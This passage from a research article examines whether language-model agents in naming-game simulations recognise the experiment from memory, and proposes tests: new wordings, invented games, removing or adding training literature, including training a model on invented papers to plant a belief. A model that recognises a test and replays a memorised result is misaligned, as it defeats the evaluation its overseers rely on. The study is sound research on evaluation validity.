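This is evidence against a strong link between recognition and behaviour, but the naming game provides little variation to test it with, because each model formed conventions in nearly all runs or in none. Comparing different wordings of the same game within one model would be more informative, and SILICA includes versions with a new cover story but the same payoffs. If a model recognised one version and not the other but played both alike, recognition would probably not be the reason for its choices.

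Removing the payoffs may also make the game harder for a model to recognise. Tanaka did this and argues that any coordination must then come from what agents learn in their prompts during the game. The populations still agreed without a description of rewards. But a model could still recognise a naming game from two players repeatedly naming the same thing.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations of social behaviour and asked them to infer what each simulation was designed to study. The models were right 47.6% of the time on average, with individual scores from about 38% to 53%. Ashery and colleagues' naming game was not among the 34.

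They also tested whether hiding the purpose of an experiment changed its result. In a simulation of social balance theory, agents update their friendships and hostilities in groups of three. The theory predicts stable, balanced patterns, such as three friends or two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated all the relationships, 60.7% of the groups were balanced. When agents had different profiles and had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%.

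Recognition may not account for the whole difference, because the new design also made the task harder. Even an agent that knows the theory will find it harder to produce a balanced group if it doesn't know who is friends with whom. The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence of recognition, since they often cited the theory by name to justify their choices. Researchers cannot make the same check in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, because its six-token limit cuts off nearly all of an agent's reasoning.

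### Whether newer models recognise more

Zhou and colleagues found the highest recognition rates in GPT-4o and Qwen-3, which they describe as stronger models. They also report that models often recognised classic experiments better than human annotators did. This suggests that recognition may become more common as models improve, but they compared only five models, from different companies and all dating from 2024 and 2025, which cannot establish a trend over time.

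Newer models may also have been trained on papers about the experiment. Ashery and colleagues published their whole prompt and reported that "M" usually beat "Q". Barrie and Törnberg then reprinted the prompt with an explanation of the game. A model trained on these papers could recognise the exact wording and might even have memorised the winning letter. Researchers who repeat the experiment with a recent model should therefore use new labels and wording, and test whether the model can complete the original prompt from memory.

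### Naming the experiment in the prompt

Researchers can also tell the agents which experiment they are in and see whether they play differently. If the agents then agree faster or more often, knowledge of the experiment can influence them, and they were probably not using all of that knowledge before. If nothing changes, either the knowledge has no effect or the agents had already recognised the game.

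Bin Tareaf included this test in SILICA, but the main article reports no result for it. The test could show little beyond a change in speed for the models that already agreed in every run of the naming game. It would be more informative for the two models that never formed conventions. If they began to agree once the prompt mentioned a naming game, that would be good evidence that a remembered result can produce agreement.

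A false description of the experiment would help to interpret the result. The prompt could keep the usual payoffs but say that the experiment studies how groups maintain a variety of names. Agents should still agree if they follow the payoffs, but agree less often if they follow the description. This would separate the effect of the description from that of the rules, but it would not show whether agents recognise the game when the prompt does not name it.

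### Inventing a new game

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the model cannot have seen. They note that this is difficult because the game must also capture something interesting about human behaviour, and researchers would have to show that models and people behave alike in it.

The new game needs a different best outcome, because the familiar strategy would still work if only the names or the story changed. For example, two agents could score only when one says "Q" and the other says "X", or when one says "M" and the other says "F". Agents that learn from the payoffs should gradually settle on one of these pairs, with about half the population saying each letter. Agents that replay the usual result would converge on a single letter and score nothing.

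Either pair would work equally well, so the population would still have to settle on an arbitrary convention. Success would show that agents can reach a kind of agreement that the standard experiments do not describe. The agents might still use general knowledge about adapting to a partner, and no new game can rule that out.

### Controlling what the model has read

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but with the literature on coordination and naming games removed for one of them. If populations of each model agreed equally quickly, that literature could not be necessary for agreement. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data.

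Even with that control, researchers would have to decide what to remove. Deleting every paper on the naming game would be fairly simple, but stories about people agreeing on a meeting place or a nickname also teach something about coordination. Removing all such text could damage the model's understanding of language and conversation. If the model then failed to agree, it might be because it could no longer follow the prompt.

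Adding literature would be easier. Researchers could train one copy of a model on invented papers reporting that groups in this game always agree, and another on papers reporting that they stay divided. If the two copies then played differently under the same prompt, the papers must have influenced them. If both copies could describe the invented findings when asked but still played alike, knowing a published result would not be enough to make a model reproduce it.

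Barrie and Törnberg also mention two ways to look for prior knowledge without retraining a model. One is to measure how well the model predicts each word of the prompt, since unusually good predictions may mean the text was in its training data. The other is to use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler components. If researchers found a component linked to coordination games, they could suppress it during play. A drop in agreement would be evidence that the model was using that knowledge, provided it could still read its history and understand the payoffs.
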